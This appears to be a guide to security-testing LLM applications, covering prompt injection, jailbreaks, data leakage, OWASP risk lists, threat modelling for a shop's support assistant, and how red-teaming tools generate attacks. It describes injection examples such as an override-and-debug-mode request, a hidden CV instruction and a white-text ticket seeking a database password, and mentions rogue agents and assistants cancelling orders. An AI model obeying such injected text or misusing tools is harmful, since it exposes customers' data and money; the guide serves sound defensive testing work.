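# Choosing AI security testing tools and using them in software quality assurance

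## What security testing of an LLM application involves

Security testing of an LLM application means attacking software built around a large language model (LLM) to find flaws before someone hostile does. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Companies combine the model with instructions, data and other software to make products such as customer-service assistants, document search and programming aids, and testers attack the whole system. Testers call this work red-teaming when they play the adversary, by hand or with automated tools.

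Older kinds of testing remain necessary, because a chatbot that resists every attack on its model can still run on a server with an open database. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, describes three strategies in *AI security testing*: conventional security testing, which looks for holes in ordinary code and servers; performance validation, which compares the model's outputs with the behaviour its makers intended; and simulated attacks on the model. Conventional testers mostly check whether an intruder can get in, while testers of an AI system, according to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, check whether an attacker, who may be an ordinary customer with a valid login, can get the system to act against its own constraints.

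### The parts of an LLM application

An online bookshop might have an assistant that answers customers' questions. When a customer types a question, ordinary code assembles a longer text and sends it to the model. That text usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only books and orders, and never reveal another customer's details. The code may then search the shop's help pages and order records and add any passages that look relevant, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The customer's question comes next. When the model replies, the code displays the reply on a web page or passes it to another program.

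Some assistants can also take actions. Their developers describe tools to the model, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model writes a request to use one, and the surrounding code carries it out. An agent is an application that does this in a loop, where the code feeds the result of each tool call back to the model, which picks the next step. Many products add a runtime filter (also called a guardrail), which inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls in live use and blocks or flags some of them.

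In a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) links many attacks on deployed models to system prompts, data fetched from outside, automatic use of the output, and agents. NIST finds that many of the weaknesses arise because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The system prompt, the help page and the customer's question arrive as one run of tokens, and nothing in that format forces the model to obey the system prompt and only read the help page.

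Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values that users supply.

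Prompt injection has no complete fix yet, and may never have one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a database processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark off untrusted text. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither gives the model an internal separation between instructions and data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can persuade it to use on the outsider's behalf. His argument is about how current models work and doesn't prove that future ones will have the same weakness. For now, a clean test report cannot establish that an application is immune, so testing is more useful for learning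 how readily attacks succeed and how much damage the surrounding software then permits.

### The main kinds of failure

**Prompt injection** is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the application. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, says it is in debug mode and asks for its hidden rules. In the indirect form, the instructions are inside something the application reads, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line of text in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. The candidate never used the system himself, and the recruiter, its user, did nothing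 unusual.

A **jailbreak** is input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, if the bookshop's assistant must never insult anyone, a customer might get it to do so by asking it to play a rude pirate. The term overlaps with prompt injection, and usage varies. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack but also writes of attackers injecting one. In practice, testers look for different results. A jailbreak has worked when the reply contains forbidden content, while an injection may have worked even if the reply is harmless, because the attacker's aim was to change a score or send an email.

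**Data leakage** happens when the application reveals information to someone who has no right to it. For example, a customer asks the bookshop's assistant about her parcel and receives a stranger's address. The information can come from the model's training data, from retrieved records or from the system prompt, which holds the application's hidden instructions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP now advises assuming that outsiders will discover the system prompt, and therefore keeping passwords and other secrets out of it.

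**Unsafe tool use** is a harmful action that the application carries out through its tools. For example, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant cancels the order. An attacker may have caused this, or the model may have misread an ambiguous question. Either way, the harm was possible because the developers had connected a tool that could cancel orders when the task only needed one that could look them up. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. According to David C, once an application calls tools based on a model's output, the worst case of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

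One of these failures often leads to another. For example, an indirect injection in a product review could cause the bookshop's assistant to fetch a customer's address and email it to the reviewer. That incident combines injection, unsafe tool use and leakage. A tester who checks only the chat window will miss most of it, because the address lookup and the email happen elsewhere.

### Terms from quality assurance

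Security tests have to fit into the routines software teams already use to catch faults before customers do. A *unit test* is a small automated check of one piece of code in isolation. For example, given an order of £20 and a discount of 10 per cent, the price function must return £18. A *regression test* repeats a check after each change, to catch a fault that has come back or a feature that has stopped working. *Continuous integration* means merging developers' changes frequently, with a server that runs the automated tests on every change. *Staging* is a copy of the live system, configured like it but without real customers, where the team tries out a release. *Production* is the live system itself. A *release gate* is a rule that blocks a release unless it achieves specified test results.

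Some parts of an LLM application suit these routines unchanged. For example, the code that decides whether a user may issue a refund is ordinary code. OWASP's testing guide recommends testing such controls without the model, by sending forged tool requests directly to the authorization layer. A request from an unauthorized user should fail every time. If it succeeds, the team has found an ordinary software bug that rewording the system prompt won't fix.

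### Two differences from ordinary testing

Tests that include the model can give different results for the same input, because applications commonly have the model draw each token at random, weighted by its estimated probability. The model may refuse a request in one run and leak information in the next, so a single pass is weak evidence of security. OWASP's guide recommends running each test several times and reporting how often a finding recurs, rather than a single pass or fail. It also recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production, since changing any of them may change the rate.

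The other difference between quality and security testing is which inputs matter. A quality test estimates how the application handles typical use, so the team collects questions like those customers ask and might accept, for example, 98 per cent correct answers. An attacker looks for one phrasing that works, then reuses or publishes it. OWASP's guide tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set, and warns against dismissing an outcome with severe consequences just because it is rare.

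Suppose an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. A team that tries it once has a 99 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and will probably record a pass. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are seldom fully independent, and a watchful operator may cut the attacker off much sooner. Even so, a failure rate that would be respectable for answer quality can provide almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

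### What vendors sell as AI security tools

Three different kinds of product are called AI security testing tools. The first kind attacks the application before release, and includes scanners and harnesses. A scanner sends a ready-made set of attacks to the application and scores the responses. A harness is a framework for running tests that the team writes or adapts. Many packages combine the two, and both produce a list of attempted attacks with a verdict on each.

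Runtime filters run in production, so unlike a scanner, a filter may stop an attack on a real customer. But the team learns little from a blocked attack about what would have happened if it had got through. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection. Teams need to measure how well a filter performs.

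The third product is a service in which hired specialists study the application, attack it for an agreed period and write up what they found. OWASP (2026) publishes criteria for evaluating vendors of AI red-teaming that cover both these services and automated testing tools. The specialists' report describes the application as it was during the test, while a team can rerun an automated suite after every change.

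The same seller may well offer more than one of these kinds of product. OWASP's March 2026 announcement lists several acquisitions of AI security specialists by large security companies, including Lakera by Check Point, SPLX by Zscaler and Calypso AI by F5. A buyer should therefore ask what a product does and at which stage, since the label "AI security platform" doesn't specify either. The kinds also interact, because a production filter can change the results of a scan. OWASP's testing guide recommends running scans through the filter. The results then describe the model and filter together, whereas a scan sent straight to the model tests a system that no customer uses.

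### The OWASP risk lists

Most vendors, testers and developers use two OWASP lists as a common set of names for the problems they find. The older list covers LLM applications in general. OWASP (2026) published its current edition at the start of August 2026, and its ten entries are as follows.

| Rank | Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
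| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data to people without a right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside contains a flaw or hidden tampering |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model to change later behaviour |
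| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Missing limits let a user run up costs, slow the service or copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | False or unsupported output looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can read back system prompts, tool descriptions or internal policies |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index behind retrieval let outsiders plant or extract content |
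| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software displays or runs the model's output without checking it |

OWASP's definition of prompt injection is broader than the one above because it includes cases where a legitimate user accidentally makes the model deviate from its intended behavior.

The order of the risks in OWASP's list deserves less weight than which risks are on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that practitioners' consensus determined three quarters of the ranking and 6,639 recorded incidents the remaining quarter. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count could also be low because injection seldom does serious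 harm, and the incident figures cannot separate the two explanations. Classification may also lower the count, because a leak that began with an injection can be recorded simply as a leak. To decide what to test first, a team needs a threat model of its own product, a statement of who might attack it and how, more than it needs the industry's ranking.

The category numbers also change between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 list kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them. The new list also renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure". The sixth entry was excessive agency in 2025 and is now unbounded consumption. A test report that labels a finding by its number is therefore ambiguous unless it also gives the year.

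The second list covers agents. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 as the 2026 edition, with more than a hundred contributors, and numbered its entries ASI01 to ASI10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ties most of them to known incidents. The first three are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, in which an agent acts with credentials that allow more than its task requires. The next three are compromised components in the agent's supply chain, unexpected code execution, and poisoning of the agent's memory, which can distort its behaviour long after the attack. The last four are forged messages between agents, failures that cascade from one automated system to the next, confident explanations that persuade people to approve something harmful, and rogue agents that pursue their own aims.

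The two lists overlap deliberately, and OWASP (2026) announced in September that the 2026 LLM edition includes a mapping to the agentic one. A bookshop assistant that only answers questions falls mainly under the LLM list, while one that issues refunds needs both. Neither list is a test plan, and some entries are beyond the reach of some tools. A scanner that sends prompts and reads replies cannot examine where a model's training data came from, so a vendor's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" can be true for some entries and have little substance for others.

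## Deciding what to test

A team should write a threat model before it chooses a tool, because otherwise it will test whatever the tool's makers had in mind rather than what its own product needs. A threat model describes who might attack, through which inputs, with what access, and what harm would follow. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, uses the term to cover accidents as well as attacks, and gives an example of each. In the attack, a company assistant can read and send email and look up private data, and attackers hide instructions in a message to make it send them that data. In the accident, a user without legal training asks a general chatbot that knows some law for advice and relies on a false answer in court, and the court may fine her.

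The same language model could power an email assistant and a chatbot that answers legal questions, but few tests would suit both. A tester would send the email assistant hostile messages and watch its outgoing mail, but would ask the chatbot ordinary questions and check its answers against the law. According to CSET, the threat model determines which tests to include and what counts as harmful output in that setting.

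### An example: the support assistant

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that can do more than the bookshop's. It answers customers in a chat window, retrieves help articles and order records, reads incoming email, and can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval.

The team begins by listing the entry points, the places where text from outside can reach the model. OWASP's testing guide names user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. The shop has only one agent, so the last doesn't apply. Chat and email are obvious entry points. The team should list email attachments separately, because a PDF or photograph may pass through different software from the message it came with. Attackers can also hide instructions in pictures, and *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OWASP now counts this as prompt injection. Help articles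 come from the shop's staff, but customers write parts of the order records, such as the delivery note and the gift message, so anyone who places an order can leave text for the model to read later.

Next the team writes down which data and privileges lie behind each entry point. Often nobody has settled the details. A customer in the chat window has logged in, but an email has only a sender's address, which is easy to forge. It may be unclear whether the assistant looks up any order number that an email mentions. The refund limit is also ambiguous. A customer with a 120-dollar order could ask for 40 dollars three times. If the limit applies to each refund separately, she gets the whole price back without any employee seeing the request, a flaw the team has found without running a test.

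The next step is to list the people who could cause harm. A dishonest customer wants money, a stranger wants somebody's address, and a prankster wants a screenshot of the assistant swearing. The list should also include people who mean no harm, such as a customer who phrases a question badly or an employee who forgets to update a help article after the returns policy changes.

The OWASP risk lists help the team identify harms, but the team has to make each risk specific to the shop. For example, "excessive agency" becomes a refund the shop didn't owe, and "misinformation" a promise it never made. The LLM list has no separate entry for offensive language, so the team has to identify that harm from the shop's own rules. Each harm then needs an observable failure criterion.

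| Harm | Who might cause it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | A dishonest customer, or an honest one whom the assistant misunderstands | The test payment system records a refund that the shop's rules forbid |
| Another customer's data | A stranger looking for an address | An invented customer's address appears in a message to somebody else |
| Hidden instructions | A curious customer, or a fraudster studying the refund rules | A reply contains a marker phrase from the system prompt |
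| False promise | An honest customer, or an out-of-date help article | A reply grants something that the current written policy does not |
| Forbidden content | A prankster | A reply contains something on the shop's written list of banned content |

OWASP's guide recommends pairing each attack input with its own method of detection. For example, if the input asks for John's phone number, any series of digits in the reply counts as a successful attack. That check would work badly for the shop, because its assistant routinely quotes order numbers. In an example that suits the shop better, an attacker adds a support ticket containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to fetch the main database password and include it in the answer. The test checks whether the assistant called the tool that retrieves the password and then took any action that sends data outside. OWASP considers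 checks on such downstream effects generally more effective than scanning the model's output. The refund criterion follows the same idea by relying on the payment record, regardless of what the assistant told the customer.

The team should agree on these criteria before it sees any results. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, give this advice for models that write code, where helpful and harmful programs can look alike. The shop has similar borderline cases, such as when the assistant gives 10 dollars to a customer whose parcel came late, which could count as a wrong refund or as good service. A team that decides after seeing the results, with a release date approaching, will be tempted to call it good service.

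Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Without that rule, an assistant could get a perfect score for avoiding wrong refunds by refusing every refund. The plan therefore needs harmless counterparts to the attacks, such as a request from a customer who is owed 20 dollars for a broken mug. OWASP's guide adds that testers should confirm each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. If a polite request for 60 dollars already goes through without approval, an attack that also obtains 60 dollars doesn't show whether the assistant can resist attacks.

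### The coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table of entry points against harms that shows which pairs have tests. The one below also shows how much of the shop's testing a generic jailbreak set, like those that come with scanners, could cover.

"Generic" means the set covers the cell largely unchanged, though the team may have to supply the marker phrase. "Adapted" means the team can use the text of the generic attacks but has to build a way to deliver it. OWASP's guide suggests a dedicated testing interface that sends the attack along the same route and through the same filters as real untrusted data. "Own" means the team must write the test, because the attack or the criterion depends on the shop's orders, rules or tools. "None" means the team has decided to leave the cell untested.

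| Entry point | Wrong refund | Another customer's data | Hidden instructions | False promise | Forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Own | Own | Generic | Own | Generic |
| Email text | Own | Own | Adapted | Own | Adapted |
| Email attachment | Own | Own | Adapted | Own | Adapted |
| Order record | Own | Own | None | Own | None |
| Help article | Own | Own | None | Own | None |

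The generic set covers two of the 25 cells as it stands, and six with some engineering. Another shop would draw the rows differently and get different numbers. Which cells the set covers matters more than how many, because none of them are in the columns for refunds and customer data, where the shop has the most to lose. They cover an embarrassing screenshot and a leaked system prompt, which should hold no secrets anyway.

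Many of the team's own tests need no special attack technique. For the email row, a tester writes from an unknown address, claims to be the invented customer, and asks the assistant to confirm where her parcel is going. For the order row, the tester places an order, writes in the delivery note that a manager has approved a refund, and then asks in the chat whether the shop owes him anything. A help article can cause harm without an attacker, for example if an employee used a real customer's order to explain how returns work.

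The team should write down why it left the four "None" cells untested. A customer who wants the system prompt can ask for it in the chat and gains little by hiding the request in an order, while only staff can edit help articles. The team may judge those risks acceptable, but it should still report the cells as untested, since OWASP's guide treats gaps in coverage as findings. Regulators and company boards will ask to see documentation of what a company tested, the attorney David Patariu said at a panel described in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. Another panellist, Kip Boyle, warned that the other side in a lawsuit might obtain the same records, and that a decision not to fix a known flaw could then look very bad. Patariu advised consulting a lawyer before testing begins.

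A mark in a cell shows only that a test exists. One email asking for an address covers little of what a stranger might try, so the team should also set a minimum number of attack cases for each cell and say whether those cases use one message or several. OWASP's guide recommends separate tests for single messages and longer conversations, because an assistant that resists a single message may still fail during a longer conversation.

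If time is limited, the team can rank the cells by severity and likelihood. OWASP's guide rates likelihood as high wherever attackers can type into the application directly. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether they can plant text unnoticed. By that reasoning, the shop should first test refunds and customer data through chat, email and order records, and leave the help articles for later.

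### Every tool has a threat model built in

CSET argues that tools have threat models too, whether or not their makers wrote them down. The inputs a tool accepts, the attacks it includes and the results it reports all imply assumptions about who will attack and what harm they will do. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone persuading an employee to open the vault. If a team with only lockpicks fails to get in, the bank may feel safe even though nobody has tested whether its staff can be persuaded.

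CSET gives the example of a testing tool that uses prompt injection to trick a company's AI assistant into emailing confidential information. The same assistant might destroy part of the company's digital infrastructure while working for a well-meaning user, with no attacker involved. The tool's results are little help in assessing that risk, because the people involved, the harm and the consequences all differ.

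The argument applies mainly to clean results. If a badly matched tool makes the support assistant reveal a customer's address, the shop has a real problem, even if the tool was designed for something else. If the tool finds nothing, the shop has learned only about the attacks the tool tried. CSET supports its case with the analogy and a survey of 23 tools and related resources. It did not measure how many flaws a mismatched tool misses, but the logic is hard to fault, because a tool that never sends an email cannot test how the assistant handles one. Buyers of testing services face the same problem. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that OWASP's criteria count it as a warning sign when a vendor focuses on model output alone and does not test tool calls or workflow actions.

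A generic set of attacks can still be worth running early, because it takes little effort and may cover gaps in the team's own threat model.

### Testing the model and testing the application

A team can attack either the bare model through the supplier's interface or the deployed application with its system prompt, retrieval, tools and filters. Attacking the bare model can reveal only one of the shop's five harms, forbidden content. The other four involve the refund tool, the order records, the system prompt or the returns policy, which the bare model doesn't have.

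Model-level tests are useful for choosing a model. Oathout and colleagues, who work for the vendor Scale AI, report results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, produced a violation 44 per cent of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent. Differences that large could matter to a company choosing a model for a coding product. They are much less useful to the shop, because a model can refuse every request for help with hacking and still treat a forged email from a customer as genuine.

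An application-level test shows whether the harm occurs in the product that customers use, but it reveals less about the cause. When an attack on the refund tool fails, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the message, or the refund code may have rejected the request. If the filter blocked the attack because it recognised a familiar phrase, a reworded version might get past it. The shop would then depend on the model and the refund code, which the test never reached. Repeating the attack in staging with the filter switched off would show whether they would stop it. The result also applies only to the configuration tested. If the shop raises its refund limit from 50 to 200 dollars, the same successful attack does four times the damage, with no change to the model.

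The application-level result should usually carry more weight in a release decision. The leaders of OWASP's LLM list advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Only a test of the whole system can check whether developers have done this.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work more finely, into the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour at run time. Resilient Cyber describes the runtime part as covering business processes and failures in how several AI components interact in production. For example, the shop's assistant might write an incorrect note on an order, and a second AI system in the warehouse might then act on it. Testing either system alone could miss the problem.

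### The order of work in OWASP's manual

In October 2026 OWASP published a fuller method for the whole job. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers models, applications and agents, and arranges the work in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described them in July, when the draft was open for public comment, so details may have changed since:

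1. **Planning.** The team sets its objectives, finds people with the right mix of skills, and agrees on what the testers may do.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Testers gather information about the target's design and defences. They might infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. **Attack surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows and guardrails, and lay known lists of threats over the chart to produce a test plan.
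4. **Exploitation.** They carry out the attacks, grouped by the kind of harm each one aims at.
5. **Persistence.** They examine whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether an attacker can push the system into restricted actions.
6. **Impact assessment.** They establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
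7. **Reporting.** They score the results reproducibly, with measures such as the attack success rate, and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. **Remediation.** The team pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, and adds the successful attacks to its regression tests.

Three of the eight phases come before the first attack. The shop's lists and matrix belong mostly to planning and mapping. Reconnaissance matters less when a team tests its own product, because the team already knows which model it bought. It can still show how much an outsider could find out. The order of the phases reflects practitioners' judgement, and NeuralTrust cites no trial comparing it with other approaches.

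The persistence phase shows that the shop's matrix leaves out time. A customer could put an instruction in a delivery note today, and the assistant might not read it until she asks about the order a month later. To catch that, a tester has to plant the instruction in one session and look for its effect in a later one.

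## How tools generate attacks

The support assistant's coverage matrix has 21 cells that need tests, and each cell needs several attack cases. Few teams will want to write and send all of these by hand, and automated tools can do much of the work. Most of these tools share a design that *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) identifies in four open-source scanners. In each test, an attacker supplies prompts and an evaluator decides whether the reply counts as a successful attack.

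Around that pair, a tool needs a way to reach the application and a way to present the results, which makes four parts:

- The **target connector** sends a message to the application and collects the reply. For the shop, it could post chat messages to the staging copy of the assistant, as the shop's own web page does.
- The **attack generator** supplies the messages.
- The **evaluator** searches the reply for a pattern, or asks another model to judge it, and returns a verdict.
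- The **report** lists the attempts and verdicts, usually with a summary figure such as the attack success rate. A full log can be too long for anyone to read, as CSET points out, but a team that has only the summary figure cannot check it.

Five well-known tools use different names for these parts: Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Promptfoo and Giskard (each made by a company of the same name), and Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

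| Tool | Target connector | Attack generator | Evaluator | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Generator | Probe, buff | Detector | Report, hit log |
| PyRIT | Target | Dataset, converter, attack | Scorer | Memory |
| Promptfoo | Target | Plugin, strategy | Grader | Results page |
| Giskard | Target | Scenario generator | Judge | Report |
| Inspect | Model | Dataset, solver | Scorer | Log |

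In garak, "generator" means the connection to the model under test, while in Giskard it means the component that writes the attacks, which can confuse anyone who uses both tools.

### Fixed sets of prompts

The simplest attack generator is a file of prompts that people wrote or collected. The tool needs that file, an evaluator for each group of prompts, and the number of times to send each prompt.

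```
for each prompt in the file:
    repeat n times:
        reply = send prompt to application
        verdict = evaluator checks reply
        record prompt, reply, verdict
```

According to garak's *FAQ*, each probe sends specific prompts to the target and collects several replies to each prompt. In a sample run from garak, a keyword detector accepted 17 of 20 replies, for a failure rate of 15 per cent. Other detectors can check the same 20 replies without further calls to the target.

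The number of calls a test needs is easy to predict. Sending 400 prompts five times each takes 2,000 calls to the application. Checking the replies with a keyword search adds almost no computation, while having a model judge every reply adds another 2,000 calls.

Fixed sets are also the most reproducible method. The attacks stay the same even though the replies may vary, so a team comparing two releases knows that a change in the results didn't come from a change in the attacks.

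Tools that use a fixed set of attacks typically fail by reporting a clean result because the attacks are out of date or don't suit the application. CSET notes that a fixed set can't cover new attack methods until a developer adds them, and that many existing tools have no active developer. A tool that uses a fixed set also can't adapt its attacks to the target's replies, as a human attacker would.

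### Automatic variation

OWASP's testing guide recommends adding variations of an attack, such as synonyms, encodings and changes of format, because a reworded attack may get past a model or filter that blocked the original. To generate these variations, the tool needs a set of starting prompts and a list of transformations.

```
for each prompt in the file:
    for each transformation:
        variant = apply transformation to prompt
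        reply = send variant to application
        verdict = evaluator checks reply against the original aim
        record prompt, variant, reply, verdict
```

PyRIT uses converters to transform prompts. In Microsoft's examples, converters turn a text prompt into a Word document, rephrase it in 100 ways, or lay its text over an image. Users can also stack converters, for example to translate a prompt and then put the translation in a document.

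Variations are easier to organise when a tool separates an attack's aim from how the request is delivered. For the shop, the aim might be to obtain the hidden instructions, and the delivery might be a role-play. Twenty aims and ten forms of delivery give 200 combinations without anyone having to write 200 prompts. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes this arrangement, calling the aims "intents" and the forms of delivery "techniques". As a baseline, garak also checks whether the model will do the forbidden thing when asked directly. As of July 2026, garak described the feature as experimental and incomplete. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security consultancy NVISO, describes a similar division in Promptfoo, where a plugin produces inputs aimed at one weakness and a strategy determines how to deliver them.

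Transforming prompts quickly increases the number of calls. With ten transformations, the 400 prompts sent five times each become 20,000 calls. Ten transformations also make 90 ordered pairs, so trying every pair would take 180,000 calls. An encoding produces the same text every time, but a model asked to rephrase a prompt may not, so the team should save the variants it sent.

Attack-generation tools usually fail by producing many prompts that represent few real attacks. A hundred rephrasings of one request still test one idea. Some variants may be too garbled for the model to interpret, and the evaluator will record its confused reply as a successful defence. OWASP says these tests mainly measure how much effort it takes to mislead the application's detection. Tools that create variations are easy to get, so resistance to a few variations mostly deters people who make no effort. That may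 be enough to prevent casual pranks, but it is weak protection against someone seeking a fraudulent refund.

### Prompts written from a description

A tool can give another model a description of the application and ask it to write attacks. These attacks can target details that a generic file doesn't contain, such as the shop's 50-dollar refund limit. The team supplies the description and chooses the types of problem to test. The team also needs an attacker model and, usually, a second model as judge.

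```
scenarios = attacker model writes tests from (description, type of problem)
a person reads the scenarios and saves the useful ones

for each saved scenario:
    reply = send scenario to application
    verdict = evaluator applies the scenario's checks to reply
    record scenario, reply, verdict
```

The reading step is recommended, but the tools will run without it. The shop's description might state that the assistant answers questions about orders, may refund up to 50 dollars, and must never disclose another customer's details. From that, the attacker model could write a test that a generic set is unlikely to contain, such as a message from someone who claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour and needs to confirm the address.

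Giskard's *How the Scan Works* explains that users can generate and run the tests in one call or in two steps. Two steps are more useful for quality assurance. A generated suite is data, so the team can store it with its other tests and replay it against a new release without paying to generate it again, though it still pays for the judge on every run.

Saving the suite also solves the main reproducibility problem. If the shop generates new attacks for every release, and the number of successes falls from eight to three, the new release may be safer or the new attacks may be weaker. The team can find out which only by running the same attacks against both releases.

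The method is limited by what the description contains. If the shop's description omits that the assistant reads delivery notes, nothing prompts the attacker model to hide an instruction in one. Even with a complete description, a connector that sends only chat messages cannot place the instruction there. CSET warns, without giving measurements, that generative AI struggles with creativity, which CSET considers fundamental to red-teaming. OWASP likewise describes fitting attacks to a system as creative work that requires understanding it, which is a good reason for someone who knows the shop to read the suite and add to it.

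### Conversations that respond to the target

In all these methods, the tool can choose its messages before the application has replied. A tool can also have an attacker model read each reply before writing the next message. For example, if the assistant refuses a refund because the customer missed the 30-day limit, the attacker model can respond with a claim that the parcel arrived two weeks late. For this method, the team supplies a goal, an attacker model, a judge and a limit on the number of turns.

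```
for each goal:
    conversation = empty
    repeat until success or the turn limit:
        message = attacker model writes next turn from (goal, conversation)
        reply = send message to application
        add message and reply to conversation
        success = judge compares reply with goal
    record conversation, success
```

garak includes a probe of this kind called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester). For each turn, the attacker model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about how it bears on the goal, a strategy and the next message. Only the message goes to the target. By default, the probe picks five goals at random from a public collection of harmful requests and allows five turns for each. It doesn't run in a default scan, so users have to select it by name.

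Each turn of a multi-turn attack needs one call each to the attacker, the target and the judge. A five-turn attempt at one goal takes 15 calls, plus a final check by a separate detector. One attempt at each of 400 goals could take 6,400 calls, though attacks that succeed early need fewer. The calls also get longer as the conversation grows.

Multi-turn tests are hard to reproduce because the attacker and the target may both respond differently next time, and one different reply can change the rest of the conversation. Replaying the attacker's saved messages helps only while the target's new replies resemble the old ones. Once they differ, the saved messages respond to things the target didn't say. The saved conversation is still valuable as evidence, because a person can read it and turn the decisive part into a regression case.

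Multi-turn tests typically fail by stopping too soon. OWASP warns that a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later, and a five-turn limit cannot reveal that. An error by the judge can also end a conversation early. In PyRIT, a "true" verdict ends a multi-turn attack immediately (Microsoft, 2026). In garak's GOAT, the judge ends the conversation, but a separate detector gives the final verdict. If the judge wrongly marks the attack as successful on turn two and the detector disagrees, garak records a successful defence, although the attack might have succeeded on turn four. The garak project recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because using one model for several of these roles may lead to missed successes.

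An experiment by NVISO gives some idea of how much revising an attack helps. The firm used Promptfoo to attack a deliberately vulnerable chatbot that could fetch documents and send email. Only an administrator was supposed to use those functions, but that rule was written only in the model's instructions, not in code. The chatbot passed 86.66 per cent of the tests when the attacks were plain requests, after a consultant corrected the score for one break that the grader had missed. The pass rate fell to 73.3 per cent, also after manual correction, with a strategy that repeatedly revises the attack. These percentages fit a suite of 15 tests with two breaks in the first run and four in the second, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. NVISO also cites research in which the technique behind this strategy needed an average of 16.2 tries to break GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024,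 which suggests that a low limit on tries would have missed many of those breaks.

### Ready-made benchmarks and flexible harnesses

Of the 23 resources in CSET's survey, 18 could run tests directly against a target system. The other five could help a tester, for example by generating prompts, but couldn't connect to the target. A team that uses one of those five has to build or find a connector.

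CSET places the tools that run tests on a spectrum between benchmarks and harnesses. A benchmark-style tool provides a set of inputs and a ready-made process for running them. It is convenient and can handle many tests at once, but its threat model is fixed. With a harness, the team supplies the data and often some code, so the tests can match the harms that concern its organization much better. CSET notes that a team without programming skills may still be limited to a harness's built-in threat models.

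CSET's typical examples are garak for benchmarks and Inspect for harnesses. The contrast is still useful, but garak has become more like a harness. According to its own description, it now combines "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes". GOAT, meanwhile, accepts goals that the team has written. Tools in this field change quickly, so buyers should check any published comparison against the current documentation.

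### What the five tools send, need and record

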